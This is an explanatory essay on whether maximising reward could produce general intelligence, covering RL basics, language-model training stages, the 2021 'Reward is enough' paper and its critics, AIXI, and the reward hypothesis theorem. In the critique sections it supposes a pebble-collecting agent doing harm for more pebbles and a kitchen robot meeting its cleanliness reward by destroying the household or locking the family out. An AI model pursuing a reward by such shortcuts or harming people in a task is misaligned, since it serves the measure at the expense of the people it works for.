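# Is maximising reward enough to produce general intelligence?

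## How machines learn from reward, from imitation and from prediction

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and chess, robots that grasp objects and, more recently, language models that work through problems in mathematics and code. In *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), four researchers at the AI company DeepMind proposed that all of intelligence, including perception, language and social skill, serves to maximise reward. Two of the four, David Silver and Richard Sutton, have since argued that AI should learn mainly from its own experience and much less from data that people produced.

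Most of today's prominent AI systems learn from more than reward. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people, and is trained with reward only late in its training process. So the argument over whether reward is enough is largely about what each way of learning contributes, and whether reward could produce general intelligence without the others.

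### The agent, its environment and the return

*Reward is enough* uses a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness as one example. The part of the robot that makes decisions is the *agent*. Everything else is the *environment*, including the plates, the people in the room, and the robot's own arms, motors and cameras. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on RL, count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes the reward, even if a chip inside the robot computes it, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set it freely would have no task left.

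At each step t the robot receives an *observation* Oₜ, such as a camera image, and takes an *action* Aₜ, such as picking up a sponge. The next observation depends on that action, on what happened before and perhaps on chance. The *history* is the full record up to now:

Hₜ = O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ

A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on this history. It can be a simple lookup table or a large neural network, and it may give probabilities for several actions instead of picking one. The environment also produces a *reward* Rₜ at every step, a single number that measures progress towards the goal. In the kitchen, a person might occasionally score how clean the room is.

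The agent's aim is to do well over the long run, so what it maximises is a total, the *return*. The usual definition counts later rewards for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose the robot has three steps left and two possible plans. Loading and running the dishwasher makes a mess at first and gives clean dishes only at the end, so its rewards are −1, 0 and 5. Wiping the counters gives rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With γ at 0.9, the dishwasher plan has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 3.05.

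| Plan | Rewards | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the dishwasher | −1, 0, 5 | 4 | 3.05 | 0.25 |
| Wipe the counters | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

With the same kitchen and the same rewards, the dishwasher is the slightly better option when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a much worse one when γ is 0.5. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite for a robot that never stops working. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

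Small choices of this kind can decide whether the agent learns anything useful. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a designer gives a maze-running robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount. The robot does not improve, because escaping after a thousand steps earns as much as escaping after ten. A reward of −1 for every step spent inside would fix this. Their general advice is that the reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when that loses the game. They add in a footnote that prior knowledge about how to play is better put elsewhere, such as in the policy the agent starts with. A language model that has just been trained to predict text is a starting policy of this kind.

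Rewards often arrive late, so most RL systems also learn a *value function*, which estimates the return the agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps following its policy. A situation can have a poor reward but a high value. Just after loading the dishwasher, the robot has earned −1, but the rewards still to come are 0 and 5, so its situation has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The return at any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after, so the return from loading the dishwasher is again −1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 3.05. The agent can therefore correct its estimate for one situation using its estimate for the next, without waiting for all the remaining rewards. Sutton and Barto suggest in their textbook's *Introduction* that the central role of value estimates may be the most important thing researchers have learned about RL in sixty years.

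A *world model* is a learned predictor of what will happen next, usually given the agent's actions. A robot with a good world model can run both kitchen plans through it and compare the predicted results before moving. RL that plans in this way is *model-based*, while *model-free* RL adjusts the policy or the value function directly from rewards. Many systems combine elements of both.

### Where the training signal comes from

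In RL, the agent learns from the consequences of its own actions, and each reward gives it little information. A reward of 2 for wiping the counter shows how well wiping went, but not whether scrubbing the sink would have gone better. The agent can find that out only by scrubbing the sink. It therefore has to split its time between actions that have worked before and actions it has not tried. Sutton and Barto point out that this trade-off does not arise in the other kinds of learning, at least in their pure forms. If every early attempt earns zero, the agent has no success to build on and may never stumble on one. People who train language models run into this problem too. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook drawn from failed training runs, devotes a chapter to rewards stuck at zero.

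Imitation learning avoids the search. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses recordings of what a teacher saw and did to train the system to choose the same action in the same situation. Every example contains a right answer, which makes learning far quicker, and Silver and colleagues grant that the method has worked well where human data is plentiful and trial and error is expensive. But somebody must already have done the task, preferably with a body much like the robot's. Recordings of a competent cook will also rarely show how to recover from dropping a bowl of batter, so a robot that drops one may have nothing to copy. Silver and colleagues also doubt that copying leads to new kinds of behaviour. They note that even a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. They accept that a system may generalise beyond its examples,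 and their critics dispute how far it can do so.

Predictive learning needs neither a teacher nor a reward. The system predicts what comes next, and the difference between its prediction and what actually happens is the training signal. Every second of video supplies such a signal, so prediction is a good way to learn how things behave. But it gives the system no basis for choosing actions. A robot could predict perfectly that a plate will shatter if pushed off the counter and still have no reason either to push it or to leave it alone.

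When a system learns from text, prediction is also a form of imitation, because a person chose each next word. A system that learns to predict the next word of an essay also learns to write like the essayist. If a developer lets it draw words from its own predictions, it produces human-like text without any reward. The objection that learning to predict does not teach a system how to act is therefore much weaker for text than for physical events such as a falling plate, where it has real force. The limits of imitation are a more serious objection for text.

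### How a language model combines the three

A language model fits the agent's loop. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or a piece of one), and the model is the policy. But in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token of an existing document, so its predictions don't affect what it observes next.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi built six open models. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and this stage took most of the computing power. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data are synthetic, or generated by software, in part by rewriting existing text. "Human data" now describes pretraining less accurately than it did a few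 years ago, although people still wrote much of the material.

A language model that has only been pretrained completes text and does not follow instructions, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains. To change this, developers usually start with imitation, training the model further on examples of good answers to instructions. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. They then train the model on human preferences, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict which answer people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some developers instead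 adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, paid workers help to improve the company's models by, among other things, choosing between answers.

The newest major part of training is RL on tasks whose answers a program can check. The program can compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. Verma distinguishes this from preference training, where the judge is a network that has learned people's tastes. The difference matters for the later argument because a reward that depends on what happens when code runs is closer to what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, one measured from consequences.

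For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the team trained five copies in this way, one each for search, office-style knowledge work, the use of software tools, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included knowing when not to answer). Each copy interacted with an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and training made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five copies into one model and used another round of imitation to fill remaining gaps, so the order of the stages is not fixed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, treats fine-tuning followed by RL as the standard recipe. It attributes essentially all of the gains from this phase to larger, more varied and more easily checked sets of tasks and practice environments, with the learning algorithms unchanged.

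Reinforcement learning (RL) still takes up a modest part of training time where developers have published a schedule. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, and fine-tuning, preference training and RL shared the other nine. RL took 4.7 days for the largest K2-Horizon model. A short stage could still contribute a great deal to a model's abilities.

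### Two readings of "reward alone"

The phrase "reward alone" can refer to the agent's *objective* or to its *data*, and evidence against one reading may leave the other standing.

On the first reading, the agent tries to maximise only reward, and it may learn in whatever way helps. The kitchen robot could watch a cook, read the dishwasher manual and build a world model, because these raise its return. On the second reading, the agent's own experience is its only source of data. It may not be trained on a library of text or recordings of cooks, and a strict version of this reading rules out books and people as sources of knowledge.

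Silver and colleagues argue that interaction is necessary, but not that it is the only source of knowledge. They list teachers and libraries among the things an agent may come across in its environment, and they expect a good agent to learn from watching others. They even accept innate knowledge, since a newborn gazelle may have to flee a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, and a designer can likewise build knowledge into a machine. But they deny that a fixed body of data could be sufficient, because it will mostly help with problems that somebody in the data has already solved. McGill University lecture slides on the paper, also called *Reward is Enough*, propose "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title, which probably would have prevented some confusion.

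A system can satisfy either of the two readings without satisfying the other. The robot that reads manuals to earn more reward satisfies only the first, while a robot that knocks things about purely to improve its predictions satisfies only the second. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Silver and colleagues offer as their main example, satisfies both, since it learned from games against itself with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end.

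A cookbook on the kitchen shelf is harder to classify. The robot's own action brings the page into view, so the page is an observation like any other, but a person wrote the recipe, and it spares the robot many failed attempts. The cookbook counts as part of the environment under the 2021 paper's definition, but the strict second reading excludes it.

Language models plainly do not satisfy the second reading, even those whose names suggest they do. Ettinger and colleagues also built a variant called RL-Zero, which applies RL on checkable tasks directly to the pretrained model. The "zero" refers to the skipped stages between pretraining and RL. The pretrained model had already trained on trillions of tokens, and the last part of that data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning.

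It is less clear whether language models also fail the first reading. Pretraining minimises prediction error, which is not a reward. A defender could answer that the pretrained model is only a good starting policy, which is where Sutton and Barto say a designer's prior knowledge belongs. The defender could add that the RL which follows has reward as its objective. This is a reasonably good defence of the idea that abilities *serve* reward, but a much weaker defence of the idea that trial and error will *produce* them, because the model can already write, translate and program before the trials begin.

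## The reward-is-enough hypothesis and the argument for it

*Reward is enough* claims, in separate sections, that abilities serve reward and that trial and error produces them. Silver and colleagues' main hypothesis is that we can understand intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, as "subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment", meaning that they are a means to that end. On this view, a squirrel sees, remembers and plans because doing so brings it more food, and we don't need a further goal such as "recognise objects accurately" to explain those abilities.

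### Three claims with similar names

The hypothesis does not say how to build such an agent. "Reward is enough" addresses this with a further claim, which can be called the *learning conjecture*, that powerful RL agents in complex environments "will in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence".

Readers often confuse both claims with Sutton's older *reward hypothesis*, which concerns which goals a reward can express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states it as the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number.

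| Claim | Subject | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hypothesis | Which goals a reward can express | A goal that no reward can express |
| Reward-is-enough hypothesis | What intelligent abilities are for | An ability central to intelligence that does not help any agent earn reward |
| Learning conjecture | Whether trial and error produces the abilities | Powerful RL agents that stay narrow in complex environments |

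Some of these claims could be true even if others were false. A squirrel's memory could still help it avoid hunger even if some human goal could not be expressed as a single number. And a perfect maximiser might have every ability on the list even if no learning method ever found one. Sutton drew this second distinction in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." However, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to the paper, points out that the original paper defines reward as a scalar, so doubts about single-number rewards bear on the paper's hypothesis too.

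### The argument

The authors do not number their premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. Some environments, including the natural world, are so complex that an agent can earn high reward in them only if it has many abilities, such as perception, memory, planning and language.
2. A behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore show those abilities.
3. Many different rewards, including very simple ones, would require much the same abilities.

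If all three hold, one simple reward in one rich environment is enough to account for general intelligence. The learning conjecture needs a fourth premise, that an agent can find a behaviour that maximises that reward by trial and error. "Reward is enough" cites game-playing programs and robots that learned to grasp objects as evidence, but acknowledges that they worked in far narrower settings than those animals live in.

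The squirrel illustrates the first two premises. Suppose its reward is a full stomach, with no separate reward for any particular skill. To avoid hunger, it still has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle nuts of different sizes on wet or windy branches, decide where to store them, remember the places months later, and mislead other squirrels about where the store is.

To support its third premise, "Reward is enough" describes an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. The agent would need to recognise pebbles and find its way to beaches. To collect more, it would have to understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry and shape stone, and perhaps found a pebble-collecting corporation. The paper concludes that intelligence does not depend on a cleverly designed reward, because the world is complicated enough to make even a trivial reward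 hard to maximise. Such an agent might also do harmful things to get more pebbles, which is a safety concern.

"Reward is enough" also argues that reward maximisation explains more than a list of separate objectives does. A theory of object recognition may describe how an animal tells crocodiles from logs, but the goal of staying alive explains why it needs to. A single goal also makes it easier to combine abilities. Go researchers used to study openings, shapes, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own methods, and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning, and it learned all of them as parts of one way of playing. This is the best evidence in the paper, although the paper itself calls Go a simple environment.

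### What reward adds to each ability

For each ability, Silver and colleagues compare the objective researchers usually train for with what an agent would need to maximise reward.

Perception systems are usually trained to make as few errors as possible on labelled examples. Reward accounts for several things that an error rate leaves out. Mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous for an animal about to swim than for one walking past. An animal that turns its head to check for predators has to stop eating for a moment. Perception can also involve action, such as hitting a nut with a rock to see whether it breaks.

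Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, disputes the hypothesis in *Reward is not enough* (2022). He objects that senses use a lot of resources, that web-building spiders manage with poor eyesight, and that someone has to weigh those resources against the benefits separately for each case. But one would expect reward maximisation to produce a spider that wastes no energy on eyes it hardly needs, as long as the reward reflects the energy used. He makes a better point about machines, which is that a self-driving car will not invent a laser scanner by trial and error, because engineers decide what sensors it has. The 2021 paper treats sensors as part of the environment and so takes them as given.

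**Social intelligence.** Game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each move at random with equal probability. A player who does so will break even on average against an opponent who always throws rock, while a reward maximiser would learn to throw paper every time. Maximising reward therefore gives an agent a reason to exploit other agents' mistakes. If the opponent also learns, the maximiser may have to bluff or randomise, so it will play something like an equilibrium strategy when that earns more reward.

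For language, the specialised objective is to predict the text in a large collection. "Reward is enough" credits this objective with real progress on grammar, summaries and dialogue, but doubts that it is sufficient. People use words to get things done, as when a salesperson chooses words that sell or a politician chooses words that win votes. Talking also takes time, which for a farmer is sometimes better spent farming. And people face situations that no collection of text covers, such as a new disease. Today's language models can handle much of this, but developers train them first on prediction and then on reward, so their success doesn't show how much the reward added.

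Researchers often test generalisation by moving a system from one dataset to another, such as from photographs to paintings. An animal that eats fruit doesn't face such neatly separated tasks. It finds a new tree every day, and one year it may be injured or live through a drought, so it must use what it learned before in new conditions. Reward explains less here than it does elsewhere, because it gives the animal a reason to generalise and a measure of success but doesn't explain why some learners generalise well and others badly.

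**Imitation.** A baby watching its mother doesn't have the record of her actions that behavioural cloning requires. It must work out how her hand corresponds to its own, and it gains more from copying her choice of food than her muscle movements. It may also learn what to avoid from someone else's mistake, or get the idea of a bridge from a log that fell across a stream. Reward would determine whom and what to copy. "Reward is enough" presents this as speculation.

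"Reward is enough" treats general intelligence the same way. If an agent's life is varied enough, even a reward for keeping its battery charged could require it to achieve many different smaller goals.

### Other candidates, and two concessions

"Reward is enough" also considers whether something other than reward could be enough. It rules out prediction alone, because prediction cannot choose actions. It allows that supervised learning from enough human data might produce every human ability, but not an intelligence that can pursue non-human goals in non-human environments. It also argues that the data an agent needs for its present problem may be so specific that it almost never occurs in a fixed dataset, whereas an agent that can act can look for it.

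Evolution is a more awkward case, since it produced every intelligent animal we know of. Silver and colleagues include evolution in their hypothesis by treating reproductive success as one possible reward, and mutation and recombination as one way of maximising it. Evolution may then explain the brain of a newborn, and learning from rewards within a lifetime may explain how it becomes an adult's. This makes evolution consistent with the hypothesis, but it weakens the support that nature gives to the learning conjecture, because much of the maximising took place across an enormous number of lives and no single agent learned its way from nothing to intelligence.

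"Reward is enough" concedes that some knowledge must be innate. A newborn gazelle cannot have learned from experience what it knows about lions, so evolution has to supply that knowledge. The paper predicts that learned knowledge will matter more as environments become richer, because no brain could hold in advance everything it might need. An early human might be born in the Arctic and need to know about polar bears and ice, or in Africa and need to know about lions and mud.

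Their second concession is that they offer no guarantee about *sample efficiency*, which is how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience. They note that one can construct environments in which learning fails altogether. They suggest that an agent could learn more from each step than a single reward number, for example by estimating value, predicting what it will observe, and watching others. Still, the conjecture sets no limit on how long learning may take, and much of the critics' disagreement is about how much trial and error learning takes.

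### Does a rich environment require intelligence?

Depending on how "rich" is defined, the first premise can assume the conclusion. If a rich environment is by definition one in which high reward requires many abilities, the premise is true but doesn't show that any actual environment is rich.

If "rich" means complex, the premise is false. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give a counterexample in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an environment where the agent's actions and observations are related in complex ways, but the reward is always at its maximum. An agent that does nothing is perfect there. They suggest that a problem is difficult when its simplest good solution is complex, regardless of how complex the environment is.

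This gives the premise content, because one can ask how complex the simplest good behaviour is for a particular environment and reward. But the answer also depends on the body. Glukhov points out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by total mass, with bacteria a distant second, and most people would call neither intelligent. A defender can reply that the 2021 paper counts the body as part of the environment, so an oak, which cannot run or climb, faces a different problem from a squirrel. That seems right, but it means that reproducing in a forest requires intelligence only of creatures whose bodies can make use of it.

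Easy solutions are a problem for the third premise. Glukhov argues that a kitchen robot could achieve lasting cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the crockery, the pets and the family. This is more of a safety problem than a counterexample, since a robot that could overpower a household would need to be quite capable. A stronger objection is that a robot could keep the kitchen clean by locking everyone out, while knowing almost nothing about crockery or children. The designer can add penalties for locking the door and for leaving the family hungry, but then the reward is no longer simple, and as Glukhov says, each such constraint is human intelligence added from outside.

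Collecting pebbles supports the hypothesis better than cleanliness does, because an agent can always collect more. Even an agent with an easy method gains by finding a better one. Cleanliness has a ceiling, and an agent that reaches it easily has no reason to learn anything else. A squirrel can also eat its fill, but its hunger returns every day, in winter as well as summer, and other squirrels are after the same nuts. So the claim that many different rewards would be enough to produce general intelligence is plausible for rewards without a ceiling and for needs that keep returning, provided the easy ways of meeting them run out, but it is much less plausible for rewards in general.

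### Is the hypothesis empty?

Herbert Roitblat thinks the hypothesis is too vague to mean much. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, he says that its authors define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure achievement by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. He compares this to the Molière character who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton nearly concedes the point. He told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

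The hypothesis could also be empty in a second way. For any behaviour, we can define a reward that is 1 for doing exactly that and 0 for anything else. The behaviour then maximises a reward, so saying that intelligent behaviour maximises *some* reward rules nothing out. Silver and colleagues see this problem and say they intend something "much stronger". A designer who rewards grammatical sentences and gets grammar has learned little, but they claim that grammar will also come from rewards for other things, such as food, because it helps an agent get them.

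This wording keeps the hypothesis from being empty, because one can fix the reward first, write down the abilities one expects, and then look for them. AlphaZero passes a small test of this kind, since its reward depended only on the result of the game and it learned to keep its king safe. But the claim is very hard to refute. "Reward is enough" refers to many possible rewards without specifying which, and if an agent never develops language, a defender can always answer that the environment was not rich enough or the agent not good enough. It also helps to separate the definition of intelligence as being good at achieving goals from the factual claim that perception, language and social skill come with it.

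Roitblat also raises the possibility that some abilities are by-products. His example, taken from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, is the triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice, which are finely decorated but exist only because arches leave gaps. Glukhov similarly doubts that literature and philosophy exist for the sake of reward, since they often bring so little to the people who produce them. If such abilities are by-products, the hypothesis is wrong about them, though an engineer might not care, because they would appear anyway.

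Roitblat also objects to the learning conjecture, arguing that reward can only select among options that already exist. His example is a mouse put in a cave, which does not learn to fly like a bat. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a way to represent the board, the form its moves could take and a method for searching ahead, and he sees no evidence that it could learn Monopoly. His general claim about reward is too strong, because a long sequence of ordinary moves can be new, and AlphaZero discovered new openings while choosing only among legal moves. But he is right that people had already turned the game into a form the program could work on, so we can learn little from AlphaZero about whether an agent could do that for itself.

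Glukhov goes further and says that a reward maximiser could never invent efficient error-correcting codes, because inventions are human creations. That claim now looks weaker. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, says that AI systems have already found faster methods of multiplying matrices. But those systems used language models that had learned from human text, so they are not evidence that reward alone could produce such inventions.

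### The charge of behaviourism

In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain behaviour, including speech, by the rewards and punishments that had shaped it. Criticism from the linguist Noam Chomsky helped put this approach, behaviourism, out of fashion. Someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" could as easily have said "crooked" or suggested lunch, and Skinner could only assume that some past reward explained the choice. Roitblat argued in TechTalks that the 2021 paper repeats this mistake.

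Silver and colleagues reply in a single sentence that RL differs from behaviourism because it lets an agent construct and use internal state, such as memories and predictions. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists never denied that organisms have internal states. They held that these states were secondary, and that genes and the history of reinforcement explained behaviour.

Both sides have a point, because reinforcement learning (RL) closely resembles behaviourism as a theory but not as a method. The theory held that consequences shape behaviour. The method discouraged talk about what goes on inside the head, whereas Sutton told AIhub that RL researchers talk about nothing else, though he admitted that he had not studied the old controversy carefully.

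RL has a better answer to Chomsky's example than Skinner had. An agent with a value function can say something it has never said before because it expects good results, so nobody has to find a past reward for that remark. When Hanson brought up the pleasure of winning a grant, Sutton explained that no reward has arrived yet, but the estimate of future reward has just gone up. This doesn't identify the underlying reward, and Sutton says of people that "we don't know what our rewards are", so as an explanation of human behaviour, the hypothesis remains about as hard to check as Skinner's.

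*Reward is Enough* (2021) also leaves open what produces the behaviour it describes. The paper is about behaviour that exhibits abilities, and an impossibly large table of prepared responses could exhibit them too. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence for their own definition of intelligence and say they do not care how the machine works, as long as it performs. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), a mathematical study of which tasks rewards can capture, leaves to future work whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

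### The ideal case: Legg and Hutter's measure and AIXI

Legg and Hutter had already worked out a mathematical version of the idea that maximising reward yields general intelligence. They begin with an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

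- Υ(π), "upsilon of pi", is the intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is an environment. It produces the rewards, so it also fixes the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
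- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the total. It halves with every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one a weight of about a millionth.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

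*Universal Intelligence* uses some small examples to show how the measure works. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very low because it plays one complicated game superbly and can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher. However, that learner fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing something different from last time, because its table doesn't record its own previous action. An agent with a slightly longer memory succeeds. In another environment, the agent can rest at the foot of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next step for a larger one. Over two steps, climbing and sliding yields about five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom. These examples illustrate the first premise,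 since the need for memory and foresight follows directly from the rewards.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Υ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step k in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be the environment. The last sum includes only programs that output exactly the given observations and rewards, both past and imagined future ones, when a general-purpose computer U runs them on the agent's actions. Each program has weight 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. AIXI learns through this sum, because programs that contradict what has happened so far drop out.

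The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the last step, m. The sums over o and r average that total across everything the environment might do, and each "max" picks the best action at a future step. The "arg max" at the front means that AIXI now takes the action that leads to the highest average, so at every step it plans all the way to step m. It also explores without any special instruction, as Genewein and colleagues explain, because finding out which program is the true one tends to bring more reward later.

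No agent earns more than AIXI on average across all these environments with these weights, though another agent may well do better in any single one. By this measure, maximising reward does yield generality in AIXI's case. But the result is partly built in, since Legg and Hutter derived their measure from earlier work that Hutter had designed around AIXI. Few of AIXI's separate abilities have been proved. Planning is written into the formula, and Hutter has shown that AIXI would learn from an informative teacher. He expected logic and creativity to emerge because they help to collect reward, but in 2012 he said that most such claims had yet to be addressed.

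A more serious limitation is that AIXI is *uncomputable*, meaning that no program can work out its actions exactly, however fast the computer. Programs can approach the right answer, but there is no general way to tell when they have reached it. One approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a very small version of poker without being given the rules, but this is a long way from general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force versions need rapidly increasing computing power to keep improving steadily. So AIXI supports the claim that an ideal maximiser would be general, but not the conjecture that a learner we could build would become general.

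AIXI also depends on a *prior*, the weights it gives to possible environments before it has seen anything. Those weights depend on which general-purpose computer one uses to measure program length, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Legg and Hutter admit that a different choice can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expect the effect to be small for capable agents and simple machines, but *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial". The prior is a kind of innate knowledge, so even the ideal reward maximiser starts with more than reward. That knowledge is limited, and Hutter remarks that a robot with AIXI for a brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery.

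AIXI also gives some support to people who favour learning from human data, because much of what it does is prediction. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a vast body of text might be a rough, practical version of AIXI's predictor, and that developers would then add planning. They say it is an open question how closely current systems follow this approach.

Finally, AIXI's generality comes from averaging over infinitely many environments, while Silver and colleagues have one environment and one reward. An agent can be nearly perfect in a single environment and useless elsewhere, as Deep Blue was. Silver and colleagues therefore have to assume that the natural world contains something like many environments in succession, with foraging one day and fleeing the next. That is reasonable for an animal's life, but it gives a different kind of generality. A squirrel may do nearly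 as well in a forest as its body allows and still do badly in most of the abstract environments included in Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure. Legg and Hutter suspect that even humans might not score especially high, because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Their measure ranks every agent on one scale, whereas Silver and colleagues expect different environments to produce forms of intelligence that can't be ranked against each other.

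## Whether a single number can express every goal

Legg and Hutter's measure, AIXI and the 2021 paper all take the reward as given, but someone building an agent starts with a goal and has to find a reward that matches it. In his reward hypothesis of 2004, Sutton proposed that a matching reward exists for "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", so that an agent would pursue any goal by maximising its expected total reward. The *expected* total is the average of the possible totals, weighted by their probabilities. The hardest objections to answer concern this averaging.

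The claim that maximising reward is enough to produce general intelligence depends on the reward hypothesis, because nobody can direct a reward-maximising agent to a goal that no reward can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) pairs Sutton's hypothesis with a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". If both are right, anyone who solves reinforcement learning has also solved AI.

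### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories* (records of what an agent observed and did) and between gambles over histories. They then identify five conditions that the preferences must meet for some reward to reproduce them. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and the fifth is new.

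1. *Completeness.* Of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good. A person who is equally happy with an apple or a banana meets this condition. A person who thinks that justice and mercy cannot be compared at all breaks it.
2. *Transitivity.* If soup is better than salad and salad is better than pasta, then soup is better than pasta. A diner who also prefers pasta to soup breaks this condition.
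3. *Independence.* If an apple is better than a banana, then a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails is better than an identical coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. A limit on an average can break this condition.
4. *Continuity.* If a feast is better than a sandwich and a sandwich is better than a house fire, then some gamble between the feast and the fire is exactly as good as the sandwich. A person who would refuse every such gamble, however small the chance of fire, breaks this condition.
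5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same event in front of two futures multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event. If a roast is worth 10 more than toast and the factor for washing up is 0.9, then washing up followed by a roast is worth 9 more than washing up followed by toast. Someone who wants variety breaks this condition. After soup at lunch they prefer salad for dinner, and after salad they prefer soup, so lunch has reversed their preference, which no factor from 0 to 1 can do.

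The third condition is the least obvious, and a goal that limits an average can break it. Suppose a household wants its robot to clean as much as possible while keeping *average* noise at 2 or below. Sweeping gives cleanliness of 3 and noise of 2. Vacuuming gives 10 and 4, which exceeds the noise limit, so the household prefers sweeping. Now suppose the robot flips a coin, cleaning on heads and resting on tails, and resting scores 0 on both measures. Sweeping on heads averages 1.5 for cleanliness and 1 for noise, while vacuuming on heads averages 5 and 2. Both are within the limit, so the household now prefers vacuuming on heads, even though it prefers sweeping when there is no coin. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that goals of this kind can also break continuity.

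Psychologists have found that people's choices violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions in many ways. Bowling and colleagues answer that how people state a goal is separate from how well they pursue it. That answer covers ordinary mistakes, but the household with the noise limit has made no mistake and might well keep its limit after thinking it over.

### What the theorem delivers

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for which the value u of a history follows this rule:

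u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is one event (an observation and an action) and h is everything after it. The rule is the same as for the return, except that the discount may differ from one event to the next. If an event has a discount of 0, such as the end of a game, nothing after it affects u. A better history always has a higher u, and the u of a gamble is the average u of its possible results. The paper also gives an efficient procedure for constructing the reward from the preferences.

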